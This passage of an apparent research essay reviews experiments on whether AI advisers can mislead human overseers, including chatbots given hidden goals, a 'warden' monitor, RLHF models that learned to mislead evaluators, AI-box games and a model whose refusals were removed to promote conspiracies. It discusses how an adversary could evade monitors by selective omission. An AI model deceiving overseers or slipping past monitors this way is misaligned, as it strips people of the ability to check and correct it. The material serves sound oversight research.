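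The trial did not test whether anyone made worse judgments, but participants in the political half rated their support for a policy before and after each conversation in which the chatbot argued for it. Those ratings could show whether an AI system becomes more persuasive after a month of contact, though the main results concern attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI.

*Talk2AI* (2026) comes closer to testing cumulative persuasion. Each participant discussed the same topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with one of four commercial language models in sessions over four weeks, and researchers measured persuasion at every session. The dataset contains more than 30,000 conversational turns linked to personality and demographic information. An analyst could check whether the same people moved each week, which would distinguish the two models, at least for opinions.

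Another randomized trial shows why time spent with a chatbot is a poor substitute for assigned exposure. In the week-by-week results of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who used the chatbot longer each day were slightly lonelier, more emotionally dependent and more prone to problematic use. Voice type and conversation type had no clear effect. Because people largely chose how long to talk, longer use may have led to loneliness or resulted from it.

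### Records from deployed systems

AI companies have far more conversations to study than any trial could collect. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

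A weekly share, like a one-session failure rate, doesn't show whether the same people are affected each time. The yearly share is also 0.15% if the same people show signs of attachment every week, but 7.8% if every week's cases are new. Knowing what share of the people flagged in one week are flagged again the next would narrow that range.

The figures also depend heavily on the detection method. OpenAI warns that it must accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. Wrongly flagging one healthy user in 2,000 would account for 0.05 percentage points of the 0.07% figure for psychosis or mania. There is also no comparison group of similar people who didn't use ChatGPT, so it's unclear how many cases ChatGPT caused or worsened, since people already in distress may turn to a chatbot.

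Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked more directly at whether conversations mislead people. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because the assistant confirmed a delusion. In 0.048%, there were signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, and many of them said they regretted messages the assistant had written for them.

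Sharma and colleagues think their estimates of actual harm are probably too low, because they miss users who never realize they have been misled or never return to complain. Their check of the classifier was fairly lenient. The classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but this standard treats "moderate" and "severe" ratings as agreeing, which matters a great deal when severe cases are fewer than one in a thousand.

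If an overseer held 1,000 conversations a year, each with an independent 0.048% risk of such a distortion, she would have a 38% chance of at least one. That is a poor forecast for a technical overseer because the rate of moderate or severe potential for harm was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% in software development. The privacy rules also limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they couldn't see whether the cases came from many users or a few.

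The study found signs of actual harm more often when users treated the assistant as an authority or were attached to it. This is a correlation, and the same people might have been easily misled by anyone. Usually, the user sought confirmation of something she already suspected, the assistant gave it, and she built further on the answer. Outright fabrication was rare. An overseer with a mistaken hunch about a contract could go wrong in the same way.

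No one in these records was trying to mislead a particular person, and both companies were working to reduce the harm. The rates measure accidental harm, so they can't show what an adversary could achieve over the same number of conversations.

### Copies without memory and overseers with one

In an idealized amplification tree, every copy starts in the same state, with no memory of earlier questions. Trust and fatigue can't build up across questions, so one-session experiments fit the tree better than they fit a workplace. But the copies also can't learn to resist an adversary, who can remember what failed with earlier copies.

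Iterated amplification, the training method meant to approximate the tree, reintroduces a real person. If she has come to place too much trust in the model that helps her by the time she gives her later answers, the model trained to imitate her may copy that trust and apply it to every question it handles.

A lab might try to make repeated sessions more like separate conversations by erasing the AI system's memory between them, but the person would still remember the earlier ones. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, removing the chatbot's memory had little effect. Participants could easily tell whether it remembered them, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 when it did and 33 when it didn't, but memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it. Even without memory, the warmer versions seemed more personal than the colder ones.

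Rotating overseers would do more, since each session would be someone's first, but it can also make at least one failure more likely. Suppose again that the failure rate in a first session is 2%. With a different, randomly chosen overseer in each of 50 sessions, the chance of at least one failure is 64% under either model. If only 5% of people are susceptible, keeping one overseer throughout cuts that chance to 5%, but if that overseer is susceptible, about 20 of the 50 sessions fail on average. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. Rotation is safer if other people can catch an isolated mistake, but more dangerous if an adversary needs only one failure.

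## Experiments in which a misleading adviser can be caught

Other people can catch an overseer's isolated mistake only if they have something to check it against. Most persuasion experiments provide no such check, because they measure people's opinions of a policy or a candidate. The experiments closest to the overseer's position are a smaller group, mostly from 2025 and 2026, in which participants answered questions with better and worse answers and an AI system recommended a worse one. In three of them, participants chose the wrong answer in 62% to 66% of decisions.

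### Changed opinions and accepted errors

Suppose a voter's support for a policy rises from 40 to 55 on a 100-point scale after she talks to an AI system. Nobody can show that she has made a mistake, since she may have learned something. Now suppose a reader of the notice sentence is 90% sure that the supplier must tell the customer, and a misleading note lowers her confidence to 60%. Her shift is twice as large as the voter's, but she still answers "yes", which is correct. An experiment that measured shifts would rank the reader as more affected than the voter, while one that counted errors would not count the reader at all.

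An accepted error is a wrong answer that a person gives after an adviser has recommended it. The adviser may have changed the person's mind, or the person may already have been leaning toward that answer and taken the recommendation as confirmation. Both kinds of error do the same damage in an amplification tree, and the fixed-strategy rate counts both. Measuring the adviser's average effect as well requires a group with no adviser, which several of these experiments lack.

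An overseer can also do more than a survey respondent. Her job is to check the adviser, so she knows it may be wrong or deliberately misleading, and she may have the contract, a calculator, a search engine or a second AI system to help her. However, she may reject sound advice. If she rejected every recommendation, she would never accept an error, but the lab would learn nothing from her. A good experiment therefore includes honest advisers, to show how much sound advice people reject.

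### A choice with one right answer

The cleanest test of accepted errors is a choice between two investment funds. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants decided how much to invest in each period and then picked one of two providers whose funds tracked the same fictional index. One provider charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller share of the final sum.

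The choice between providers has a right answer, which depends on the size of the payments. Suppose the first provider takes 1 from each payment and 4% at the end, and the second takes 4 from each payment and 1% at the end. Someone who pays in 200 each period keeps 199 × 0.96 = 191.04 of each payment with the first provider and 196 × 0.99 = 194.04 with the second. The second is better whatever the market does, because gains and losses in the index multiply both figures equally. For someone who pays in 50, the first is better, by 47.04 to 45.54. A participant in the real experiment could find the better provider by writing both fees as percentages of the payment and adding them up.

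Participants chose between two providers and, according to the University of Bayreuth (2026), where the researchers work, earned more if they chose well. One group chose without advice. The others first talked to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote either the better or the worse provider, selected at random. About 64% chose the better provider without advice, compared with 87% when the chatbot promoted it and 34% when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

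The fixed-strategy rate for this chatbot is therefore about 66%. The average effect is much smaller, 29.3 percentage points, because 36% of people made the mistake unaided. If promoting the worse provider never led anyone to switch to the better one, the chatbot misled about 46% of those who would otherwise have chosen correctly.

In the two chatbot groups, 13% of people went against the chatbot when it promoted the better provider, and 34% did when it promoted the worse one. Even if no one would have gone against it in both cases, these add up to 47% of people, so at least 53% would have taken whichever provider it promoted.

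In one version, the chatbot appeared as a service of the investor's bank, and another participant, playing the bank, earned a bonus if the investor followed the chatbot's recommendation. Investors knew that the bank had an interest in their decision, but the chatbot influenced them just as much. When both promoted the worse provider, the bank's chatbot lowered the share of correct choices by 13.6 percentage points more than human advisers working for a commission did. This gap was smaller, but did not disappear, when the human advisers were financial advisers by profession.

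The participants had all the information they needed to find the right answer, as an overseer with the whole contract would. Many of them did not know which calculation to do. Professionals would probably have done better, but the experiment used them only as advisers.

### Advisers with hidden goals

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) tested AI advisers whose goals the participants did not know. Each of 233 people worked through three scenarios, either about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about personal troubles, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every scenario had one option the researchers designed to be best and three that would do some harm. Participants rated all four options out of ten, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

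All three advisers ran on GPT-4o and received the participant's personality scores. One was designed to help. Another had a secret scoring rule that gave it 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and none for the best one. The third had the same rule and a list of established psychological tactics.

In the scenarios about purchases, the odds that someone rated the harmful target above the best option were 5.24 times as high when the adviser had a secret goal, and 7.96 times as high when it also had the list of tactics. In the scenarios about personal troubles, the figures were 5.52 and 5.71. Sabour and colleagues found no clear evidence that the list helped the adviser overall.

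Odds ratios are hard to convert into failure rates. If 10% of people with the helpful adviser preferred the harmful option, odds 5.24 times as high would mean that 37% of people with the manipulative adviser did. If 30% did with the helpful adviser, the figure for the manipulative one would be 69%. The experiment also had no group without an adviser, so some of the difference may come from the helpful adviser steering people away from the harmful option.

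Sabour and colleagues call their findings preliminary, since the scenarios were hypothetical and participants lost nothing by choosing badly. Some of the "right" answers are also more objective than others. Anyone can check whether a tracker exceeds the stated budget, but the best way to handle a quarrel depends on psychologists' judgment. Jiang and colleagues, who studied shopping and service assistants with hidden sales goals, point out that Sabour's participants still rated the manipulative advisers as helpful, so a user's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an adviser is manipulative.

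### A second model that issues warnings

People might do better with help. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) gave some participants a "warden", a second AI system that read the conversation and could privately warn them but could not block or edit the adviser's messages.

Each of 120 people made four decisions with an AI adviser: which of two candidates to hire, how much access to their files to give a coding assistant, which strategy to pitch to a board, and which of three funds to buy. In two of the four, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. In the other two the adviser was honest, partly so that participants would be less likely to suspect manipulation. This makes their situation less like that of an overseer, who starts out suspicious.

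The share of decisions that went the way the hidden goal required fell from 65.4% without a warden to 30.4% with one. The drop was 45 percentage points for the funds, 39 for file access, 38 for the board pitch and 19 for hiring, where it was not statistically significant.

Nobody in this experiment decided without an adviser, so the 65.4% is a fixed-strategy rate, and the adviser's average effect can't be calculated. Some people would have chosen wrongly without an adviser, as 36% did in the Bayreuth experiment. The warden removed nearly all of the adviser's influence if these decisions were about as hard as the Bayreuth ones, but left a lot of it if they were much easier.

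The warden also made people more wary of honest advisers, whose success fell by 8.6 points. It tended to treat an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm only when at least about 20% of advisers are misleading, since 8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0) is 0.197. In the experiment, half were misleading. If only one in a thousand were, the warden would be worth using only if catching one deception mattered at least as much as losing roughly 250 pieces of good advice.

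Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 conversations in which AI systems played the person being advised, across 14 scenarios. Misleading advisers succeeded in 34.7% of cases with no warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the simulated person, and 10.8% with one as capable as the adviser. This is encouraging for a lab that would rather trust an old, weak model as the warden than a new, strong one. However, the simulated people were unreliable stand-ins, because any single model made much more uniform choices than people did and predicted people's choices badly.

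Neither experiment made getting past the warden part of the adviser's task. An optimizer rewarded for fooling both the person and the warden would look for messages that the warden considers harmless. Jiang and colleagues give some idea of what these might look like. They trained detectors to decide, from a customer's conversation alone, whether an assistant was using the customer's distress or lack of money to push an option. Compared with 50% for guessing, the detectors were right 79% of the time from the assistant's reply alone and 83% when they also read the customer's message.

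It was harder to tell whether the business had set the assistant a goal at all. When the assistant's instructions were to conceal its goal and write like a neutral adviser, two human annotators correctly judged 56% and 66% of 50 sampled replies. A detector trained on openly pushy replies did no better than chance on replies that gave only plain facts. Training on several styles of concealment helped considerably, even with a style missing from the training data, but a detector trained on that style did better.

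An adversary would use plain facts on the notice sentence. If he quoted it accurately but withheld the definition of "Notice", neither a warden nor a suspicious reader would find a manipulative phrase to object to. Jiang and colleagues had no customers read the replies, so they didn't measure how often people are misled. In research with more than 10,000 participants, Google DeepMind found that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds.

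### Advisers that are honestly mistaken

An adviser can mislead without having a hidden goal. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Few participants knew these subjects. Participants first answered alone, then questioned a language model, GPT-3.5, for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and suggested ways to cross-examine it, such as clearing the conversation and asking about each answer separately.

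Each person's set included exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers tested it beforehand. In 120 of these 192 cases (62.5%), the participant did not end up with the right answer. Across all questions, 45% of people's unaided answers were wrong. So the model probably made people's answers worse on the questions it got wrong, although those questions may also have been harder for people.

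Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to see why they had succeeded. In 20 of them, the model had given the correct answer this time. Another 12 succeeded for other reasons, such as the participant already knowing the answer or clicking an option they hadn't intended. In the remaining 40, the participant drew contradictions out of the model or pieced together the answer from what it revealed. Alert people, with coaching and about seven minutes per question, thus caught the error themselves in roughly one case in five.

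Their suspicion also made them less accurate on the other questions. When the model's original answer was right, participants' final answers were right only about 82% of the time, so their overall accuracy was 71%, compared with 75% for the model alone.

Half the participants first read two arguments by a language model, one for each answer. They did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. The setup resembles a very short debate, and the result suggests that hearing the other side helps people notice errors. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the model was trying to argue both sides equally, which an adversary wouldn't do.

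In a second experiment, people checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching the internet, and some also had a research plan written by GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even in wrong ones. In the published version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues stress that these results concern only the simple methods they tested and have little bearing on scalable oversight in general.

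They also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse than those who didn't. Much of the team's advantage may have come from people answering when they knew and copying the model when they didn't. That works well when the model is honest and usually right, but it lets an adversarial model determine the answer to every question the overseer can't answer herself, which are the questions she needs an adviser for.

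GPT-3.5 was weak and had no incentive to defend its mistakes. An earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), tested models whose training did provide an incentive. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of rewarding answers that people are likely to approve. Evaluators then had three to ten minutes to judge each answer to a reading-comprehension question or a programming problem. Training made the answers more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

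Rewarding these models for approval was enough to make them deceive people without being told to, as in Williams and Carroll's experiments with simulated users. Among the experiments with people in this section, only this one used an optimizer to shape the advice. Its search was still limited, because the models learned from an automatic estimate of human approval and never practised against evaluators whose errors they could observe.

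In other oversight experiments, some of them older, researchers randomly assign an adviser to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and so became less accurate as the advisers improved. They also cite AI safety researcher Fabien Roger's argument that a fair test should train the adviser to be convincing. They agree that this would be a harder test, but their own adviser had no such training.

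### Professional analysts

Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, describes a version of this that Anthropic tried with 50 professional analysts. The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advice programme run by a fictional farming cooperative. They had to decide how to measure productivity, which comparison method to use, how much of the data to cover, and how to weight it. Each decision had two defensible options that would lead to different results.

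A coin flip, which the analysts didn't know about, determined which options the agent favoured. The agent had to argue persuasively without distorting the data, and to concede if the evidence pointed to the other option.

On average, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The coin flip decided which option the agent preferred, so analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time. As with the two funds, if about 14% of choices go against the agent whichever option it argues for, at most 28% of analysts would reject its advice for one option or the other, so at least 72% would take either option on its advice.

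Analysts who had a preference before they talked to the agent switched 60% of the time when it argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. These figures come from a fraction of 200 decisions by 50 people, so they could easily be off by about ten points.

Both options were reasonable, so no analyst made a mistake by following the agent. The experiment therefore measures influence rather than error, and its 86% isn't comparable to the 66% from the fund choice. An analyst who would accept either of two sound methods might still reject an unsound one. However, the agent followed honesty rules that an adversary would ignore.

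The last step of the task was closer to a question with a right answer. The analysts had to recommend whether to extend the programme to all members, and they could compare their results with a threshold, a gain of 3% to 4%. When the agent advised extending it, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when the agent advised against it. This 18-point difference was far smaller than those in the earlier decisions. But the earlier decisions had produced the results, so an agent that fails to persuade analysts at the last step can still influence their recommendation through those decisions. The same could happen in a tree, where a person near the top checks the logic of an answer that depends on a definition someone else chose.

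The analysts were mostly unaware of the agent's part in their thinking. 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes word for word, but only 15% acknowledged the source. About half thought the final recommendation was more their own than the AI system's, yet the agent had influenced them roughly as much as it influenced the rest. Anthropic's researchers caution that they made the agent's preferences stronger than usual to measure their effect.

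### Stronger advisers, repeated attempts and trained overseers

The adviser, the number of misleading recommendations and the warning people received differed from one experiment to the next.

| Decision | Model giving the advice | Misleading recommendations per person | What people knew about the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a fund | GPT-5 mini | 1 | Nothing, or that a bank would profit |
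| Purchases and personal troubles | GPT-4o | 3 | Nothing about its goal |
| Hiring, files, pitch and investment | Gemini 3 Flash | 2, with 2 honest ones | Nothing, or the warden's warnings |
| Law, medicine and Lojban | GPT-3.5 | 1 in 4, by mistake | That it was sometimes wrong |
| Evaluating a programme | Claude Code | None, as both options were defensible | Nothing about the coin flip |

None of the five experiments included a search for the most misleading advice. The researchers wrote instructions and used whatever the model produced, so the results are rates for fixed strategies, which a search might have raised. The closest thing to a comparison of strategies was the list of psychological tactics, which had no clear effect. But trying one extra set of instructions is little evidence of what trying a thousand would find.

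The models in the first four rows were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Khan's result suggests that a stronger adviser would mislead more people. The fund-choice experiment suggests the same, since its chatbot was more effective than human advisers, largely because its arguments were better.

A failure rate pooled over several attempts doesn't show whether the same people failed each time. In the warden experiment, people without a warden faced two misleading advisers each and failed 65.4% of the time. If failures were independent, 88% of these people (1 − 0.346²) would have failed at least once, but if the same people failed both times, only 65% would have. The individual records would show which figure is closer.

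The analysts were the only professionals among the people being advised, and they had trained in statistics, not in resisting an adviser. Knowledge of a subject helps an overseer check an answer, while practice with manipulative advisers might help her notice what the answer leaves out. General ability seems to be a weak substitute for either. In Recchia's first experiment, people who scored higher on a numeracy test were slightly more accurate, but scores on a test of resisting intuitive wrong answers made no detectable difference to accuracy.

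Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that researchers have barely examined the cognitive side of human supervision, and that people's expertise limits what they can verify. Training people against manipulation may not help, since phishing training achieved little in a large healthcare organization. To test it, an experiment would need to compare trained and untrained overseers facing the same adviser, ideally one that had already practised on people with the same training as the trained group.

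The people most alert to manipulation were probably the gatekeepers in AI-box games, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2002. One player acts as an AI confined to a computer and tries to persuade the other, a gatekeeper who has resolved to keep it there, to release it. They talk by text for at least two hours. Yudkowsky has reported playing the AI five times and persuading the gatekeeper to release him in three. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can check what persuaded them. The gatekeepers were volunteers playing a role, although those in the last three games had offered stakes of thousands of dollars. Even if they had been a random sample of careful people, three releases in five games would be consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 95%.

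## What research ethics permits

Yudkowsky arranged the AI-box games privately, among volunteers. A university would need an ethics board's approval to repeat them with a few hundred people. Most researchers would also need approval to measure how often an adversary can mislead a careful reader. Ethics rules forbid researchers to cause real harm, but they allow deception about harmless matters, such as a leaf question about a fictional contract, if the researchers take certain precautions.

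### Rules on risk, consent and deception

In the United States, the principles behind these rules come from the Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote in 1979. The Commission had in mind abuses such as the Tuskegee study, whose researchers withheld effective treatment from poor Black men to observe untreated syphilis. The Commission named three principles in the report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing any risk against the benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

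A study of manipulation conflicts with respect for persons almost by design. The Commission's examples of disrespect include withholding information that someone needs to make a considered judgment, which is what an adversary does when he hides the definition of "Notice". But the Commission allowed for "compelling reasons", and it accepted that some research fails if participants know everything about it. Researchers may leave things out on three conditions:

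- Telling participants would ruin the research, and not merely inconvenience the researchers.
- Participants face no undisclosed risk that is more than minimal.
- The researchers have an adequate plan to debrief people afterwards, where that is appropriate.

Researchers must also answer direct questions about the study truthfully. This is difficult when the study tests AI advisers that mislead people, because a participant may ask the adviser whether it is trying to mislead her, and an adversary would say no. Participants could agree beforehand that the adviser may lie about itself, and a human researcher could answer their questions about the study.

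The Common Rule, which HHS and 15 other agencies adopted in 1991, turns the principles into regulation. Its basic requirements are review by an ethics board, documented informed consent and a written assurance that the institution will comply (AmeriCorps, 2022). The rule applies to research that those agencies conduct or fund, so it may not cover a company that pays for its own study. The rule considers a risk minimal if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations.

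Studies that use a "benign behavioral intervention" are among those exempt from most of these requirements. In the wording adopted by the Social Security Administration, such an intervention is brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect, and the researcher has no reason to expect participants to find it offensive or embarrassing. Playing an online game would qualify. According to HHS's *Attachment B* (2017), the exemption covers only adults, and "brief" applies to the intervention but not to data collection, so researchers could mislead someone for ten minutes and question her again months later.

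A study that deceives people about its nature or purposes loses this exemption unless they agree to the deception in advance. According to the official explanation quoted by Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College, participants must be told beforehand that they will be unaware of those purposes or misled about them. Without this agreement, the study needs approval from a review board, which can permit incomplete consent only if the risk is minimal and other conditions are met.

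Asking volunteers to agree in advance to being misled does little harm to research on overseers. An overseer already knows that someone may have written the text in front of her to mislead her. Volunteers are in much the same position if a researcher tells them that some of the notes attached to a contract are misleading, without saying which. The same warning would spoil most persuasion experiments, because voters and shoppers don't usually get one.

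Other experiments would be much harder to approve. Researchers could not ethically persuade people to move their real savings or stop taking a medicine just to see whether the persuasion worked. Recreating the case of the politician whose trusted assistant turns him against an adviser would mean damaging a real relationship, probably over months. Ethics rules thus most clearly exclude experiments on long-term trust, which short experiments already fail to cover.

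### Invented funds, supplements and charities

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* is the fullest example of a study designed within these limits. Akbulut and colleagues cite the Belmont Report in arguing that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible. They note that the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. No ethical experiment could demonstrate harm on that scale, so they measured small effects on harmless choices. An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the work.

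The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). About two-thirds of the participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model always had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to prefer the riskier of two funds. For half of these people, it was told to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, it was told to pursue the goal without inventing information or deceiving anyone. The remaining third, the control group, turned over cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI system.

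Nearly all the options offered to participants were fictitious. In the finance studies, people believed they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, such as £1,000, between two invented funds, then decided whether to stake a bonus of about £1 on their choice. In the health studies, they could give up some of a bonus for a trial of an invented supplement. In the policy studies, they could donate some of their bonus to a campaign group that didn't exist. The researchers didn't let participants leave the browser window, so that they wouldn't discover the deception. The session ended with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood it.

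An AI judge checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies when the instructions called for them and in 8.8% when they didn't. People's choices differed much less between the two sets of instructions. The table gives the share of people who switched from the opposite side to the one promoted to them, calculated from the researchers' counts.

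| Subject | Cards only | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The researchers compared the two versions of the AI system on four outcomes in each of three subjects: strengthening an existing view, switching sides, agreeing to a small action such as signing a petition, and committing money. The version with manipulative tactics did significantly better on three of the twelve comparisons, but on none of the four in public policy, the only subject where the researchers counted tactics. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's views, but they may not have caused it, since a model might use guilt when someone is already resisting.

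The tactic counts are also rough. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human labels on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. On a small sample of these, experts' labels agreed only weakly with the AI judge's, though more than with laypeople's.

The 65% in the finance row is the share of participants who changed their minds under a fixed strategy. It is not an error rate, because neither fund was the wrong choice. The control group also read one-sided persuasive cards, so the gap between the columns measures what a conversation adds to those cards, not the full average effect of persuasion.

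Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that an online experiment without real harm is very different from real life. They tested only text and only one person at a time, and they didn't test highly personalized techniques aimed at vulnerable people. They suggest that the model's safety training on health topics may have made it less engaging on those topics. The health cards, which imitated reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A lab's overseers would be yet another population, so the study's rates might not apply to them.

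### Misleading people and then correcting them

Researchers can try to instil false beliefs, not just shift harmless preferences, if they can undo the effect afterwards. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person rated the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), then discussed it with an AI system that argued either for or against it. A fact-checking program rated 91% of the theories false.

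The first of four studies used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had retrained to rarely refuse requests. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The difference in size between the two effects could have been due to chance. Shifts of at least 40 points were more common towards the truth, occurring in 16% of people when the system argued against their theory and 7% when it argued in favour.

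After the system had encouraged people to believe a theory, they read that the system might have used false information. A second AI system, given the whole conversation, then rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, the correction also left people more sceptical than they had been at the start.

MIT's ethics committee judged these studies exempt. The consent form warned people that information in the study might not be accurate, and nobody misled by the system could finish without receiving the correction. MIT therefore let researchers argue for false and sometimes disturbing theories, using a model whose safeguards they had removed. Misleading an adult about a clause in a fictional contract should be easier to justify.

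The evidence that corrections work covers only the first few minutes afterward. Costello and colleagues measured belief just after people had learned that the AI system had misled them, when some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In the first study, the misleading conversations also increased belief in other conspiracy theories, but people rated those theories only before the correction. The researchers kept only participants whose initial rating was between 25 and 75. Someone who firmly rejects a theory, or is already sure that the notice sentence obliges the supplier to tell the customer, might be much harder to persuade.

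Debriefing also makes it difficult to test the same person twice, which is the obvious way to find out whether different strategies mislead the same people. After the correction, Costello's participants were more sceptical than when they arrived, so they would have been better prepared for a second attempt. Researchers could debrief participants only after the last attempt, but people would then hold false beliefs for longer.

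In the third study, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When asked to support a theory, it then raised belief by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than before. In about 15% of these conversations it didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue in favour, its effect was 64% as large as before. Only 5.9% of its claims were clearly false, and it persuaded people largely by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context.

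Withholding the definition of "Notice" would work the same way. So an experiment can test one of the most relevant ways to mislead an overseer without lying to her, although she would still need a debriefing.

### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

A team at the University of Zurich studied persuasion on Reddit without asking permission or telling users that they were in an experiment. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the team posted AI-generated replies from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The replies appeared on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* puts the number of comments at more than a thousand. The accounts posed as a sexual assault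 survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Researchers checked the comments for harmful content before posting them.

The forum's moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked for a public apology. The Decoder reports that they also wanted the results to stay unpublished. In Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the moderators point out that OpenAI had used data from the same forum "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects". Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* describes the company's legal threats.

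Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. The researchers and the university argued that the importance of studying AI persuasion justified breaking the forum's rules. The university later announced an investigation and said that the researchers had decided not to publish. According to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, it also told reporters that it intended to review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. The article's headline includes the claim that AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than people's, which no peer-reviewed paper supports.

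American rules didn't govern a Swiss university's study, but the Belmont conditions help explain the objections to it. The Commission let researchers hide some features of a study from people who had agreed to take part, but the forum's users hadn't agreed to take part. Some of them may have confided in a supposed survivor of sexual assault, which could carry more than minimal risk.

The secrecy made the experiment more realistic, because people who argue online don't expect researchers to be testing them. Overseers expect to be misled, so studying them doesn't require the kind of secrecy that caused the scandal in Zurich.

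### Which way safeguards push the estimate

Ethical safeguards bias the failure rate an experiment measures, most obviously downwards, because boards restrict what the adversary may do. Akbulut and colleagues also ran conversations with simulated users, where they could prompt the model to act more adversarially than was acceptable with people. Manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of replies when the instructions called for them and in 22.3% when they didn't, about twice the rates with real participants. The researchers think differences between real and simulated users probably explain the increase, so the comparison doesn't show how much the restriction mattered. Even so, removing strategies from the set S can lower the best-strategy rate and the per-person worst-case rate but can't raise either.

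Safeguards built into the AI system can have a much larger effect. In the fourth study by Costello and colleagues, participants talked to one of four commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when told to support it. GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14 points, because it argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations despite the instruction, and refused outright in another 15.6%. This result reflects the model's training, so an experimenter who had used only GPT-5.2 might have wrongly concluded that AI systems can't mislead people. An adversary would pick a more obedient model. Researchers can do the same, or remove a model's refusals as Costello and colleagues did, though they then have to keep the resulting model secure.

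Excluding vulnerable people also lowers the measured failure rate. Suppose a screening questionnaire removes 5% of volunteers, 60% of whom would have failed, and 10% of the rest fail. The measured rate is 10%, but the rate for all volunteers would be 12.5%. This matters less for a lab that screens its overseers carefully, provided its screening works as well as the experimenter's and no overseer later becomes ill or isolated.

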